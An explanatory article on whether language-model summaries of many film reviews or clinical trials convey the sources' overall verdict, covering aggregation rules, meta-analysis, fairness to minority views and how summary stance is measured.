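# Do language-model summaries of many sources convey their overall sentiment or effect?

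## What should a summary of sources that disagree convey?

Multi-document summarization is the task of turning a set of documents on one subject into a single short text. Research on automatic summarization has often used news articles. Five newspaper reports of the same earthquake mostly agree, so a summarizer can do a decent job by keeping what they share and dropping the repetition. Film reviews and clinical trials are harder to summarize. Reviews of a film all judge whether it is good, and trials of a drug all test whether it works, but their answers conflict. A summary will leave readers with an overall answer even if nobody intended to give one. The question is whether that answer matches the balance of the sources when a language model writes the summary.

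Such paragraphs are now common. Online shops show generated summaries of customer reviews, search engines answer queries with text that draws on several web pages, and medical tools summarize multiple trial reports. The film site Rotten Tomatoes has an AI assistant, aRTi, which recommends what to watch based on the site's scores and its critic and audience reviews.

### Accurate sentences, wrong verdict

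Suppose ten critics review a film. Seven dislike it, mainly because the plot makes no sense and the film runs for three hours. Three like it. A language model reads all ten reviews and produces this:

> The lead actor gives a warm performance. The desert photography is gorgeous, and the score lifts the quieter scenes. The final half hour is moving.

A fact-checker will find support in the reviews for each of these sentences. The three favourable critics admired the actor and the ending, one unfavourable critic conceded that the photography was beautiful, and another liked the music. But someone who reads the whole summary will think that critics liked the film, when 70% of them did not.

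A summary can have factual support without fidelity to the aggregate, or the reverse. A sentence has factual support if some source backs it up. Fidelity to the aggregate depends on the whole text, including what the writer selects, emphasizes and leaves out. The summary above has full factual support but poor fidelity. "Most critics disliked the film and complained about the dubbing" has the opposite fault if no review mentions dubbing, because the verdict is right but the complaint is invented.

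Real reviews contain plenty of material for the first kind of error. Rotten Tomatoes counts 185 critic reviews of *Gigli*, a 2003 romantic comedy, and 6% of them are positive. That is about eleven reviews, enough to fill a paragraph with praise. Some praise also changes meaning out of context. Salome Gonstad, reviewing the film for Comic Years, wrote that Jennifer Lopez "lights up the screen every time she's on it", but explained that this hurt the film because nothing else in it was as interesting.

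### Film reviews

Rotten Tomatoes is one of two running examples below because it pairs a large set of opinions with both a number and a human-written summary. The number, called the Tomatometer, is the percentage of professional critic reviews that are positive. Each review counts as either Fresh (positive) or Rotten (negative), even if it is lukewarm. Critics who submit their own reviews choose the label, and the site's curators choose it for the rest, sometimes after asking the critic.

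The summary is the "Critics Consensus", a sentence or two in which a staff member sums up the reviews. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024) used 9,095 of these summaries and the 244,000 reviews behind them, around 27 per film. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study of whether summarization models get the overall verdict right without explicit instructions on how to combine the sources.

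A human-written reference summary is a useful comparison, but it isn't a gold standard. DeYoung and colleagues give *The Fifth Element* as an example of a film with mixed reviews, whose summary ought to convey that critics disagreed. Rotten Tomatoes puts it at 71% positive from 70 reviews, so roughly twenty critics disliked it. The site's staff-written consensus calls the film "visually inventive" and "a fantastic piece of pop sci-fi", while Duane Byrge of *The Hollywood Reporter*, quoted on the same page, found it "visually monotonous". The consensus correctly conveys that reviews were positive overall, but it omits the disagreement.

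### Clinical trials

The other running example has higher stakes and needs more vocabulary.

A randomized clinical trial tests a treatment by letting chance decide which people receive it and which receive an alternative, often a placebo (an inactive substance that looks like the real drug), so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The effect size measures how differently the groups fared. If 60 of 100 children on a drug are free of pain after two hours, against 40 of 100 on placebo, the effect is 20 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio. No effect would be a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, stress that studies can only estimate the true effect, so every estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty. One such measure is the standard error, roughly how far an estimate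 tends to stray from the truth by chance.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, assuming the treatment did nothing. Small values count as evidence against that assumption, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. In *P-values*, Bacchetti warns that misinterpretation is rampant in health research and that nobody should use a p-value to establish a negative result. A trial with few patients can easily miss a real effect.

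A systematic review collects the studies that bear on one medical question, using eligibility criteria and methods that the reviewers fix in advance. Cochrane, a non-profit network, is the largest organization that produces these reviews. According to Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in the *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook, its reviews of treatments focus mainly on randomized trials, and the World Health Organization drew on dozens of Cochrane reviews for its guidelines on malaria and breastfeeding. Because guidelines draw on these reviews, an error in conveying what a review found can spread widely.

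Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the trials' effect sizes statistically. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe most methods as variations on a weighted average:

$$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i W_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the effect that trial $i$ estimated and $W_i$ is the trial's weight. The weight is commonly one over the square of the standard error, so halving the standard error quadruples the weight. Larger trials have smaller standard errors, so they count for more.

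Pooling can produce a conclusion that appears in none of the individual reports. Suppose four equally large trials each find that a drug raises the share of patients free of pain by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 7 points. Each trial has a p-value of about 0.15, so each report will probably state that there was no significant difference. Pooling the trials leaves the estimate at 10 points but halves the standard error to 3.5, which lowers the p-value to about 0.004. A model that reads "no significant difference" four times and concludes that the drug doesn't work has misjudged the evidence, even though it repeated its sources accurately. The *Mini-tutorial on statistical analysis* from ISAPP, a scientific association for probiotics research, gives a real example from a 2017 Cochrane review of probiotics against one type of infectious diarrhoea. Of the review's 21 trials, 17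 were not significant individually, but the pooled result showed an effect.

DeYoung and colleagues used roughly 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 trials. Each review includes the reviewers' prose summary and the meta-analysis that the prose is supposed to reflect. One review, of ibuprofen for migraine in children, rests on two small trials. According to the report of one trial, ibuprofen stopped a migraine within two hours twice as often as acetaminophen (paracetamol). According to the other, ibuprofen was effective and well tolerated, "particularly in boys". The pooled effect was significant. The reviewers wrote that "low quality evidence" shows that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom". A faithful summary would need to convey both their positive verdict and their considerable caution.

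### A definition of synthesis

The set-up of DeYoung and colleagues covers both examples. Take $n$ sources on one subject. Source $j$ has a stance $z_j$, which is the sentiment of a review or the treatment effect in a trial report. They call this property latent because it is implicit in the text. An aggregation rule $G$ turns the individual stances into one aggregate stance $z$, and in both examples they take it to be a mean or weighted mean:

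$$z = G(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j z_j$$

The $\alpha_j$ are weights, and if they average to 1, this is the same formula as the one for meta-analysis. For film reviews, set $z_j$ to 1 if the review is positive and 0 if it is negative, and give every review a weight of 1. Then $z$ is the Tomatometer, and for the ten constructed reviews it is 0.3. The share of positive reviews may not be the right thing to report, because two films can both score 50%, one because every critic was lukewarm and the other because half of them loved it and half hated it. DeYoung and colleagues want a summary to reflect the range of opinion as well as the mean, but their formula only captures the mean.

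The summary, $\hat{y}$, has a stance too. To estimate it they use a measurement model $g$, a separate model that reads a text and assigns it a stance. Synthesis then means producing a summary whose stance matches the aggregate stance of its sources, and the test for it is whether

$$g(\hat{y}) \approx z$$

The constructed summary fails. Any reasonable $g$ would place it near 1, and the reviews average 0.3.

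This test is only as good as $g$. On the ibuprofen review, the software that DeYoung and colleagues used classified the reviewers' cautious sentence as reporting no significant difference, which contradicts the meta-analysis. The medical stance is also much cruder than the formula suggests. They asked whether a text reports a significant effect, yes or no, and checked the answer against whether the pooled p-value was below 0.05, rather than comparing effect sizes. Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance*, guidance for its review authors, warns that labels like "statistically non-significant" can mislead, and that a significant result may or may not be important. The yes-or-no version can catch a summary that reverses the finding, but not one that turns a small benefit into a large one.

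### Why word overlap misses the verdict

A more traditional way to score a summary is to compare its wording with the reference summary. The standard tool is ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive words). ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs.

To see the problem, take a reference summary that reads "The trials show that the drug does not reduce pain in children", and two candidates:

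| Candidate | Verdict | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trials show that the drug does reduce pain in children. | Wrong | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Young patients got no more relief from it than from placebo. | Right | 0 | 0 |

The first candidate omits only one word of the reference, but that word determines the finding. The second shares no words with the reference. ROUGE gives "not" the same credit as "the", so it cannot distinguish a reversed conclusion from a trivial change of wording.

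Real summaries are rarely this extreme, but a system can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. In the film experiments of DeYoung and colleagues, summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4 tracked the Tomatometer more closely than those of any other system, but their ROUGE-1 score was the third lowest of the fifteen systems. Length probably explains part of the low ROUGE-1 score, since GPT-4 wrote about four times as many words as the Rotten Tomatoes staff.

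The usual way of training a summarization model on reference summaries has a similar weakness. It rewards the model for assigning high probability to each successive word of the reference. A model can get very good at this, and write text that looks just like a critics' consensus, without learning to weigh the reviews.

### Three requirements

If a summary is supposed to synthesize its sources, three things should hold, and each of them is testable.

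A summary's stance should match the aggregate of its sources, as defined above, across many films or medical questions. A film that 30% of critics liked should get a summary that reads as mostly negative, and one that 90% liked should get a positive one.

**The summary's stance should change when the mix of sources changes.** If four of the seven negative reviews are removed from the constructed case, the share of positive reviews rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the summary should read as evenly divided. DeYoung and colleagues treat this as a consequence of matching the aggregate, but it is worth testing separately. *Gigli* may appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model could call the film a disaster without using the reviews it was given. That summary would match the Tomatometer on the full set of reviews. If the model were given only the eleven or so favourable reviews,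 and still relied on the film's reputation, its summary would probably no longer match them.

**A summary's stance should not depend on the order of its sources.** Critical opinion of a film is the same whichever review someone reads first, but a language model receives the reviews as one long text and may not give them equal weight. This can be tested by shuffling the same reviews, generating a new summary each time, and measuring how much the stance varies. Low variation means little by itself, because a system that called every film's reviews mixed would show none. That system would fail a second test, in which the proportion of positive reviews changes and the summary's stance should change with it.

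## Which average is the right one to report?

The test $g(\hat{y}) \approx z$ compares a summary with a single aggregate stance, but a set of sources usually has several. The value of $z$ depends on the aggregation rule $G$, and sensible rules can give different results for the same reviews or trials. A summary can therefore match one average but not another.

### How many critics liked it, and how much

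Take three constructed films, each with ten reviews, and count a rating of 6 or more as positive.

| Film | Ratings out of 10 | Share positive | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 6s | 100% | 6.0 |
| B | six 9s and four 3s | 60% | 6.6 |
| C | five 9s and five 3s | 50% | 6.0 |

Film A's share of positive reviews is 40 points higher than film B's, but its mean rating is lower. Both numbers are correct. The share estimates how likely a critic is to recommend the film, while the mean estimates how highly critics rate it. "Critics unanimously recommend it" is true of film A, but a reader who takes that to mean the film is great will be disappointed.

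Rotten Tomatoes publishes both kinds of number. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site converts critics' ratings into an average out of 10, leaving out reviews that carry no rating. The Tomatometer includes those reviews, so the two figures may cover different sets of critics. The site also says that one review with 3 out of 5 may count as Fresh and another as Rotten, depending on whether the critic leaned towards liking the film. Since 3 out of 5 is the same as 6 out of 10, film A's perfect Tomatometer would fall to 50% if five of its critics had leaned the other way, even with every rating unchanged. The audience score uses a fixed cut-off instead, counting a rating as positive only if it is at least 3.5 stars out of 5, so film A would score 0% if everyone in the audience gave it three stars.

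Metacritic, another review site, uses a third kind of average. Its staff convert each review to a score out of 100 and give more weight to critics and publications they consider better or more prestigious. They then adjust film scores on a curve, which spreads them out. Weights alone can change the ranking. If the four critics who disliked film B counted double, its mean rating would drop from 6.6 to about 5.6, below film A's.

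This matters for DeYoung and colleagues' film experiments, which compared the sentiment of each summary with the Tomatometer. A good summary of film A would sound lukewarm, because all ten critics were lukewarm. A measurement model that scores warmth would probably place it near the middle of the scale, far from the target of 100%. Across thousands of films, the share of positive reviews and the average warmth presumably rise and fall together, so the comparison is still informative. For a single film, though, a gap between the two numbers doesn't prove the summary is wrong.

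### Agreement and division

Like the Tomatometer, a mean rating can hide the difference between lukewarm agreement and division. Films A and C both average 6.0, but all of film A's critics thought it was passable and none of film C's did. "Reviews were mixed" could describe either film. Metacritic's score is ambiguous in the same way, because Metacritic intends a film with completely divided reviews to score close to 50, and a film that every critic found mediocre would get roughly the same score.

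A measure of spread distinguishes the two films. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the mean, is 0 for film A and 3 for film C. A written summary can convey the same difference by saying that critics found film A "watchable but forgettable" and "either adored or detested" film C.

Readers react to divided opinion, but not uniformly. He and Bond (2015), in *Why Is the Crowd Divided?*, argue that people interpret disagreement among reviewers according to how much they expect tastes to differ for that kind of product. Disagreement about a film is easy to put down to taste, but disagreement about a printer is more worrying because some printers may not work. Stanford GSB (2017) describes research by Christian Wheeler, Baba Shiv and Bella Rozenkrants in which the effect of divided ratings also depended on what people were buying and why. A summarizer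 usually doesn't know the reader's purpose, which is a reason to mention the division and let the reader interpret it.

Readers can easily miss intensity even when they see the whole distribution. The ten studies in *Seeing Stars* (2018) found that people sort customer ratings into positive and negative, and give too little weight to the difference between a 4 and a 5 or between a 1 and a 2. So they judge by something like the share of positive reviews. A summary should convey more than that share, because prose can express intensity more easily than a bar chart can, but a summary that says six ecstatic critics "liked" film B leaves the intensity out.

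### Three inconclusive trials, one clear result

For clinical trials there is much more agreement about how to average, and the most intuitive method is wrong.

When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, such as a heart attack, researchers often express the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a value below 1 means fewer heart attacks with treatment. Statisticians pool the logarithms of these ratios. On the log scale, 0 means no effect, and halving the odds is as far from 0 as doubling them.

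A weighted average that uses one over the squared standard error as each trial's weight is called inverse-variance weighting. Deeks and colleagues explain the choice of weights: they make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. If trial $i$ has standard error $SE_i$, the standard error of the pooled estimate is

$$SE_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/SE_i^2}}$$

Suppose three trials of a drug each find a log odds ratio for heart attack of −0.30, with a standard error of 0.18. The odds ratio is about 0.74, so the odds of a heart attack are about a quarter lower with the drug. Each trial alone has a p-value near 0.10. Pooling the trials leaves the estimate at −0.30 but shrinks its standard error to $0.18/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.104, which lowers the p-value to about 0.004.

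Vote counting means judging a treatment by how many of its trials reached statistical significance. None of the three trials did, so this method suggests that the drug has no effect.

In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, the Cochrane handbook's chapter on reviews without meta-analysis, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable" because it groups trials that were too small to detect a worthwhile benefit with trials that found none. They also cite a result by the statisticians Hedges and Vevea that the method's chance of detecting a real effect tends towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

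If the constructed drug's true log odds ratio is −0.30, a trial with a standard error of 0.18 has about a 38% chance of reaching significance. Suppose a reviewer concludes that the drug works only if most trials are significant. The reviewer will be right about 33% of the time with three trials, 21% with eleven, and 1% with 101. Adding trials makes the wrong verdict more likely because the share of significant trials settles closer to about 38%, which is less than half.

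Few people would defend this rule if they saw it written down, but it is easy to follow without noticing. McKenzie and Brennan give "most studies found" and "3 of 10 studies showed improvement" as examples of wording that amounts to an informal vote count. A reader can't tell from the second example whether the other seven studies found harm, found nothing, or found the same improvement in fewer patients. People and language models are both likely to write such sentences when condensing ten abstracts.

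### When reviewers cannot pool

Sometimes trial reports omit the numbers that a meta-analysis needs. McKenzie and Brennan accept three fallbacks, all of which lose information.

Reviewers can report the median and range of the effects, which ignores the size of the trials. They can also combine p-values, for instance by Fisher's method, which computes $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$ from p-values that all test for an effect in the same direction. For the three constructed trials, the combined p-value is about 0.006. Combining p-values only tests whether at least one of the trials has a real effect, and doesn't measure the size of that effect.

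The third fallback is to count how many trials point in each direction, ignoring significance. All three trials favour the drug, which is a better description than "zero out of three". It is still weak evidence by itself, because if the drug did nothing, all three trials would point the same way a quarter of the time, like three coin tosses.

McKenzie and Brennan consider these methods potentially better than describing the trials one by one, which can give some findings undue prominence and leave readers to do their own vote count. They want reviewers to name the method they used and word their conclusions cautiously. A language model that has only the abstracts could faithfully write "all three trials favoured the drug, but the reports don't allow a pooled estimate", but not "the trials found no effect".

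### Weights and variation between trials

Three identical trials make pooling look simpler than it is. Add a fourth, much larger trial with a log odds ratio of +0.02 and a standard error of 0.06. It found essentially no difference. The same four trials now support quite different statements:

| Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count of significant trials | 0 of 4 |
| Count of trials that favour the drug | 3 of 4 |
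| Unweighted mean | Odds ratio 0.80 |
| Inverse-variance, fixed-effect | Odds ratio 0.94 (0.85 to 1.04) |
| Inverse-variance, random-effects | Odds ratio 0.84 (0.68 to 1.04) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of average effects reasonably compatible with the data. In the fixed-effect row, the large trial has 75% of the weight. That row's confidence interval relies on the assumption that every trial estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis instead assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, perhaps because the patients or doses differ, and estimates the average of those effects. Each trial is then one draw from a range of effects, so small trials get relatively more weight. Here the large trial's share falls to 39% (using the DerSimonian-Laird method, a standard way to estimate the variation). Deeks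 and colleagues don't recommend either approach for every case.

"Most trials found a benefit" is true of these four trials but badly misleading. The target that DeYoung and colleagues used is also ambiguous here. They write that a review's prose should generally agree with the direction of the pooled estimate, but their yes-or-no test is for significance. Both pooled estimates favour the drug, and neither is significant. A summary that reported a possible small benefit would therefore match the direction but fail the significance test.

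Variation between trials is the medical counterpart of divided critics, and an average can hide it just as well. Deeks and colleagues warn that quoting an average may mislead if some trials show benefit and others harm. They also correct a common misreading of random-effects results. The confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average effect, and it can be very narrow even when the effects themselves vary a great deal. A prediction interval describes that variation:

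$$M \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE(M)^2}$$

Here $M$ is the average effect, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across trials, $k$ is the number of trials and $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier from the t-distribution, close to 2 when there are many trials. Suppose twenty trials give an average log odds ratio of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and $\tau$ is 0.20. With the same multiplier for both intervals, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.67 to 0.82, so there is little doubt that the drug helps on average. The prediction interval runs from 0.48 to 1.14, so the drug might halve the odds in some settings, and in a few it might have no effect or do slight harm. "The drug works" is therefore correct as a description of the average effect, but it overstates what we can expect at the next hospital.

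### Confidence in the result

Even a perfectly computed average can deserve little trust. Cochrane reviewers grade their confidence in each finding with GRADE, a scheme that over 100 organizations use, including the World Health Organization. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, describe its four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A body of randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

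- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the trials;
- inconsistency, meaning differences between results that nobody can explain;
- indirectness, for instance if the trials studied different patients from the ones the review asks about;
- imprecision, usually because there were few patients or few events;
- publication bias, which arises when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

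Each problem usually lowers the certainty rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious. Non-randomized studies generally end up at low certainty because the groups they compare may have differed from the start.

A statistically precise estimate can still rest on low-certainty evidence. In one of the handbook's examples, six trials with 1,246 passengers found that compression stockings reduced swelling on long flights by an average of 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, with a confidence interval of only 4.5 to 4.9. The reviewers still rated the evidence as low certainty because the measure of swelling was not validated or blinded to who wore the stockings. A model that relied on the numbers alone would express far too much confidence in the result.

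The verb should reflect the certainty rating, and cutting words like "probably" or "may" to shorten a summary changes the finding. In the table for another of the handbook's examples, on children taking antibiotics, probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea in those under five, for whom the evidence is of moderate certainty, and "may decrease" it in older children, for whom the certainty is low.

A correct summary can therefore be less confident than every one of its sources. Inconsistency between trials can't show up in the results of any one of them. The report of a successful trial won't normally mention that two failed ones went unpublished. Indirectness depends on the reviewer's question, since a trial in people with diabetes may be entirely convincing about them and less so about everyone else. This is how the Cochrane reviewers of ibuprofen for childhood migraine could write "appears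 to improve" when the investigators in one of their two trials had flatly called the drug effective. Pooling the three small heart-attack trials, by contrast, justifies more confidence than any one of them could alone. A summarizer that copied the average tone of its sources would be wrong in both cases.

### How much room for the minority?

Opinions have no standard errors. If seven critics dislike a film and three like it, the three disagree with the majority rather than measure its view imprecisely. A summary has to give them some space, and researchers have proposed competing standards for how much.

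*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) sets out the two basic ways to weight groups of sources in a summary. Proportional representation gives each group a share of the summary equal to its share of the sources, while equal representation gives every group the same amount of text, whatever its size. The groups may be political camps or demographic categories, or they may be the people who liked something and the people who didn't.

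Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, allow both standards and any other split a user prefers, but they use the proportional one in their experiments because they think a summary should compress its sources while keeping the original distribution. Readers also tend to take the amount of space as a hint about numbers, which makes proportionality a natural default. Zhang and colleagues call a summary unfair if any group's share of it falls below a fraction $\tau$ of that group's share of the sources (this $\tau$ is unrelated to the one in meta-analysis). With their usual setting of 0.8, a summary of seven negative and three positive reviews must give at least 56% of its content to the negative side and 24% to the positive side, if the reviews are equally long. They suggest a strict threshold for political opinions and a looser one for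 product reviews, down to 0 if each view only has to appear. But a threshold of 0 would let a summary leave a group out entirely, so guaranteeing a mention requires a separate rule.

Strict proportionality leaves small groups almost no space in a summary. Rotten Tomatoes' staff-written summaries average about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 6% of the reviews of *Gigli* are positive, so those reviews would get about two tokens. That may not matter much for *Gigli*, but if two of fifty reviewers report that a chair collapsed under them, most buyers would want to know. Equal representation would make room for those two reports, but the summary would read as if the chair had collapsed under half of all buyers.

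In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also object to proportionality, but because reviews repeat each other. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the 33% that are negative are spread evenly over four. A proportional summary has to praise one topic twice to include enough positive text. They add that a language model can write "most" or "a few", so one sentence can represent thirty reviews and text length no longer has to indicate how many people held a view.

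Their alternative, Equal Coverage, requires that a review's chance of having its content covered by a summary sentence should not depend on which group it belongs to. Let $p$ be the average probability that a review supports a summary sentence, and $p_k$ the same average for group $k$ alone. The score for $K$ groups is

$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p - p_k|$$

and lower is fairer. The all-praise summary of the ten constructed reviews makes four claims. All three favourable critics support the ones about the actor and the ending, and a single unfavourable critic supports each of the other two. Coverage is then 0.50 for the favourable reviews, 0.07 for the unfavourable ones and 0.20 overall, for a score of about 0.21. Now take a summary with one complaint that six of the seven unfavourable critics share and one compliment that all three favourable critics share. Its score is about 0.04,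 even though each side gets one sentence.

Li and colleagues compared the two standards by asking people to judge summaries of Amazon reviews, and report that Equal Coverage matched their definition of fairness more closely. The comparison used only 25 summaries, chosen because the two standards gave conflicting results for them. It doesn't settle whether that definition is right for readers who want an overall verdict.

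Equal Coverage can also miss a wrong verdict. "Most critics found the plot incoherent, but a few admired the lead actor" and "A few critics found the plot incoherent, but most admired the lead actor" contain the same complaint and compliment. Li and colleagues estimate coverage by checking whether each review, taken alone, supports a claim, and a single review can't establish what most critics thought. Swapping "most" and "a few" could therefore reverse the verdict while leaving the score almost unchanged. A summary is free to give a minority its own sentence only if it gets the quantifier right.

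In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) propose a second measure, Coverage Parity, for a system's whole output. A single summary may lean negative by chance, but a system is biased if its summaries usually do. They point out that such a system could put customers off good products. Coverage Parity averages the signed differences in coverage over many summaries before taking absolute values, so errors in opposite directions cancel out and a consistent lean remains.

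Those who argue most strongly for including minority views worry that summaries will report a consensus that doesn't exist. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify opinions in the Rotten Tomatoes data. They found that for about 40% of films, critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the performances. They propose aggregating the reviews by belief merging, a technique from logic. It selects the description of a film, with a positive or negative judgement on each aspect, that conflicts least with the individual reviews.

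How well this protects a minority depends on what "least" means. If seven critics call the plot bad and three call it good, "bad" conflicts with three reviews and "good" with seven. Minimizing the total number of conflicts on each aspect therefore reproduces the majority view. Minimizing the worst conflict with any single critic would favour compromise, but then one critic with an unusual view could pull the description away from the other nine. A summary can avoid that trade-off by stating the balance and the dissent separately, as in "seven of ten critics disliked the film, mostly for its plot, while the other three admired its lead actor." This keeps the proportions and still tells readers why someone might enjoy the film.

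## How is the stance of a summary measured, and how reliable is the measurement?

To check whether a summary's stance matches the aggregate stance of its sources, researchers need to express both as numbers for each film or medical question. The sources' aggregate stance is often already available as a Tomatometer score or a pooled p-value. The summary's stance is harder to get because someone has to read the text and judge it. With thousands of summaries, researchers use a measurement model instead, and its errors affect every conclusion about the summaries.

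### The procedure

DeYoung and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. Choose the stance: sentiment for films, and a significant effect or none for treatments.
2. Get a target from outside the summary, here the Tomatometer or the meta-analysis. Neither depends on how anyone worded the summary.
3. Find or train a measurement model on separate data. For sentiment they took BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review fragments with graded sentiment scores. For treatments they used RobotReviewer, existing software that classifies reports of clinical trials.
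4. Apply the same measurement model to human and machine summaries.
5. Compare the readings with the targets.

Training the measurement model on separate data in step 3 keeps the comparison between human and machine summaries fair. A model trained on Rotten Tomatoes' own consensus texts would have learned the staff's phrasing, and might have measured the sentiment of human summaries more accurately than that of machine ones. SST also draws on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, so DeYoung and colleagues checked a quarter of their reviews by hand for overlapping passages and found none. Similarly, if a system uses a measurement model to choose among its own drafts, that model can't then score the result independently.

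Chu and Liu (2018), in *MeanSum*, had already used a simpler version of this test on summaries of eight Yelp reviews each. They trained a classifier to predict a review's star rating from its text, applied it to each summary, and counted how often the prediction equalled the rounded mean rating of the reviews:

$$\text{sentiment accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{CLF}(s_i) = \mathrm{round}(\bar{r}_i)\right]$$

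Here $\mathrm{CLF}(s_i)$ is the predicted rating of summary $i$ and $\bar{r}_i$ is the mean rating of its reviews. The bracket counts as 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise, so a summary that misses by one star scores the same as one that misses by four. Two businesses with mean ratings of 3.4 and 3.6 get different targets. The classifier was right about only 72% of reviews. If it errs as often on summaries, a system that always conveyed the mean rating correctly would score about 72%.

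### High correlation with a constant bias

Film sentiment is continuous, so DeYoung and colleagues reported correlations instead of exact matches. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation. The height and steepness of the line don't affect r.

Take four constructed films with Tomatometer scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three systems that summarize their reviews.

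| System | Measured sentiment | r | Slope | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too warm | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0.040 |
| Lukewarm | 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Erratic | 0.3, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.025 |

The first system makes every film sound 20 points better than it is, so a film that 40% of critics liked comes across as a modest success. Its correlation is still perfect because the bias is the same for every film. The second system's correlation is also perfect, although it barely distinguishes a flop from a hit. The regression slope, which is the change in measured sentiment per unit change in the target, shows the second problem but not the first. The erratic system has the lowest correlation but also the lowest mean squared error.

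R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Whether it catches errors that r misses depends on how researchers calculate it. If they first fit a straight line, R-squared is just the square of r and misses the same errors. If they compare the raw readings with the targets, the first system's R-squared falls to 0.2. DeYoung and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.696 for human summaries, close to the square of their r (0.699), which suggests that they fitted a line.

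Using correlations is defensible for films. The Tomatometer counts favourable critics while the BERT model measures something like warmth, so a constant gap between them could come from the mismatch of scales rather than from the summaries. But we can't tell from the correlations whether a system's summaries are too positive overall. Scoring human summaries with the same model provides a rough check, since a mismatch of scales should shift human and system summaries by a similar amount.

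### The sentiment model and the human benchmark

On the consensus texts written by Rotten Tomatoes staff, the BERT model's scores correlated with the Tomatometer at r = 0.836. The mean squared error was 0.022, or a typical error of about 15 points on a 100-point scale. That is accurate enough to tell a panned film from an acclaimed one, but individual scores are unreliable. Most readers would struggle to say which of two generated summaries of the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan* is more favorable, but the model gave 0.243 to the one that complained of "stale, obvious jokes" and 0.434 to the one that called the jokes "embarrassingly crass and often crude".

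Random errors like these weaken correlations, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the errors are unrelated to the target, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times r_{\text{instrument}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the target and the stance that the summaries really convey, and $r_{\text{instrument}}$ is the correlation between that stance and the readings. With an instrument at 0.90, summaries that truly track the Tomatometer at 0.95 will appear to track it at about 0.86. Even perfect summaries would only reach 0.90.

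The human figure of 0.836 reflects two kinds of error, so it can't be taken as this ceiling. A staff writer may misjudge the balance of the reviews, or omit the disagreement for the sake of a good line, and the BERT model may score the summary incorrectly. Either error lowers the correlation. GPT-4's summaries reached 0.900, so the ceiling must be at least that high for GPT-4's texts. If the BERT model scores human texts equally well, the true correlation for the human summaries is between 0.84 and 0.93, and the writers' errors account for part of the gap between 0.836 and a perfect correlation.

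The model that measures sentiment may be less accurate on the human-written summaries than on GPT-4's. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 benefited from writing longer summaries. A longer text gives the measuring model more evidence to average over, while the sentiment of a short one may depend on a single pun. GPT-4's lead over the human writers could therefore be partly an artefact of measurement.

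### As accurate as always answering "no effect"

The medical instrument is much less reliable. On the prose summaries written by Cochrane's reviewers, RobotReviewer's classification agreed with the meta-analysis 68.6% of the time, which DeYoung and colleagues call a "reasonable (if weak)" measure. But this score appears to come from their development set of 360 reviews, and only 31.4% of those have a significant pooled effect. Software that always answered "no effect" would therefore also score 68.6%.

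Macro-F1 exposes this. The F1 score for each answer is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the answer is right when given) and recall (how many of the cases where it is correct get it), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, which gives the rarer one equal weight. Always answering "no effect" gives an F1 of 0.81 for "no effect" and 0 for "effect", so its macro-F1 is about 0.41. RobotReviewer's was 0.577, so its answers do carry some information about the effect.

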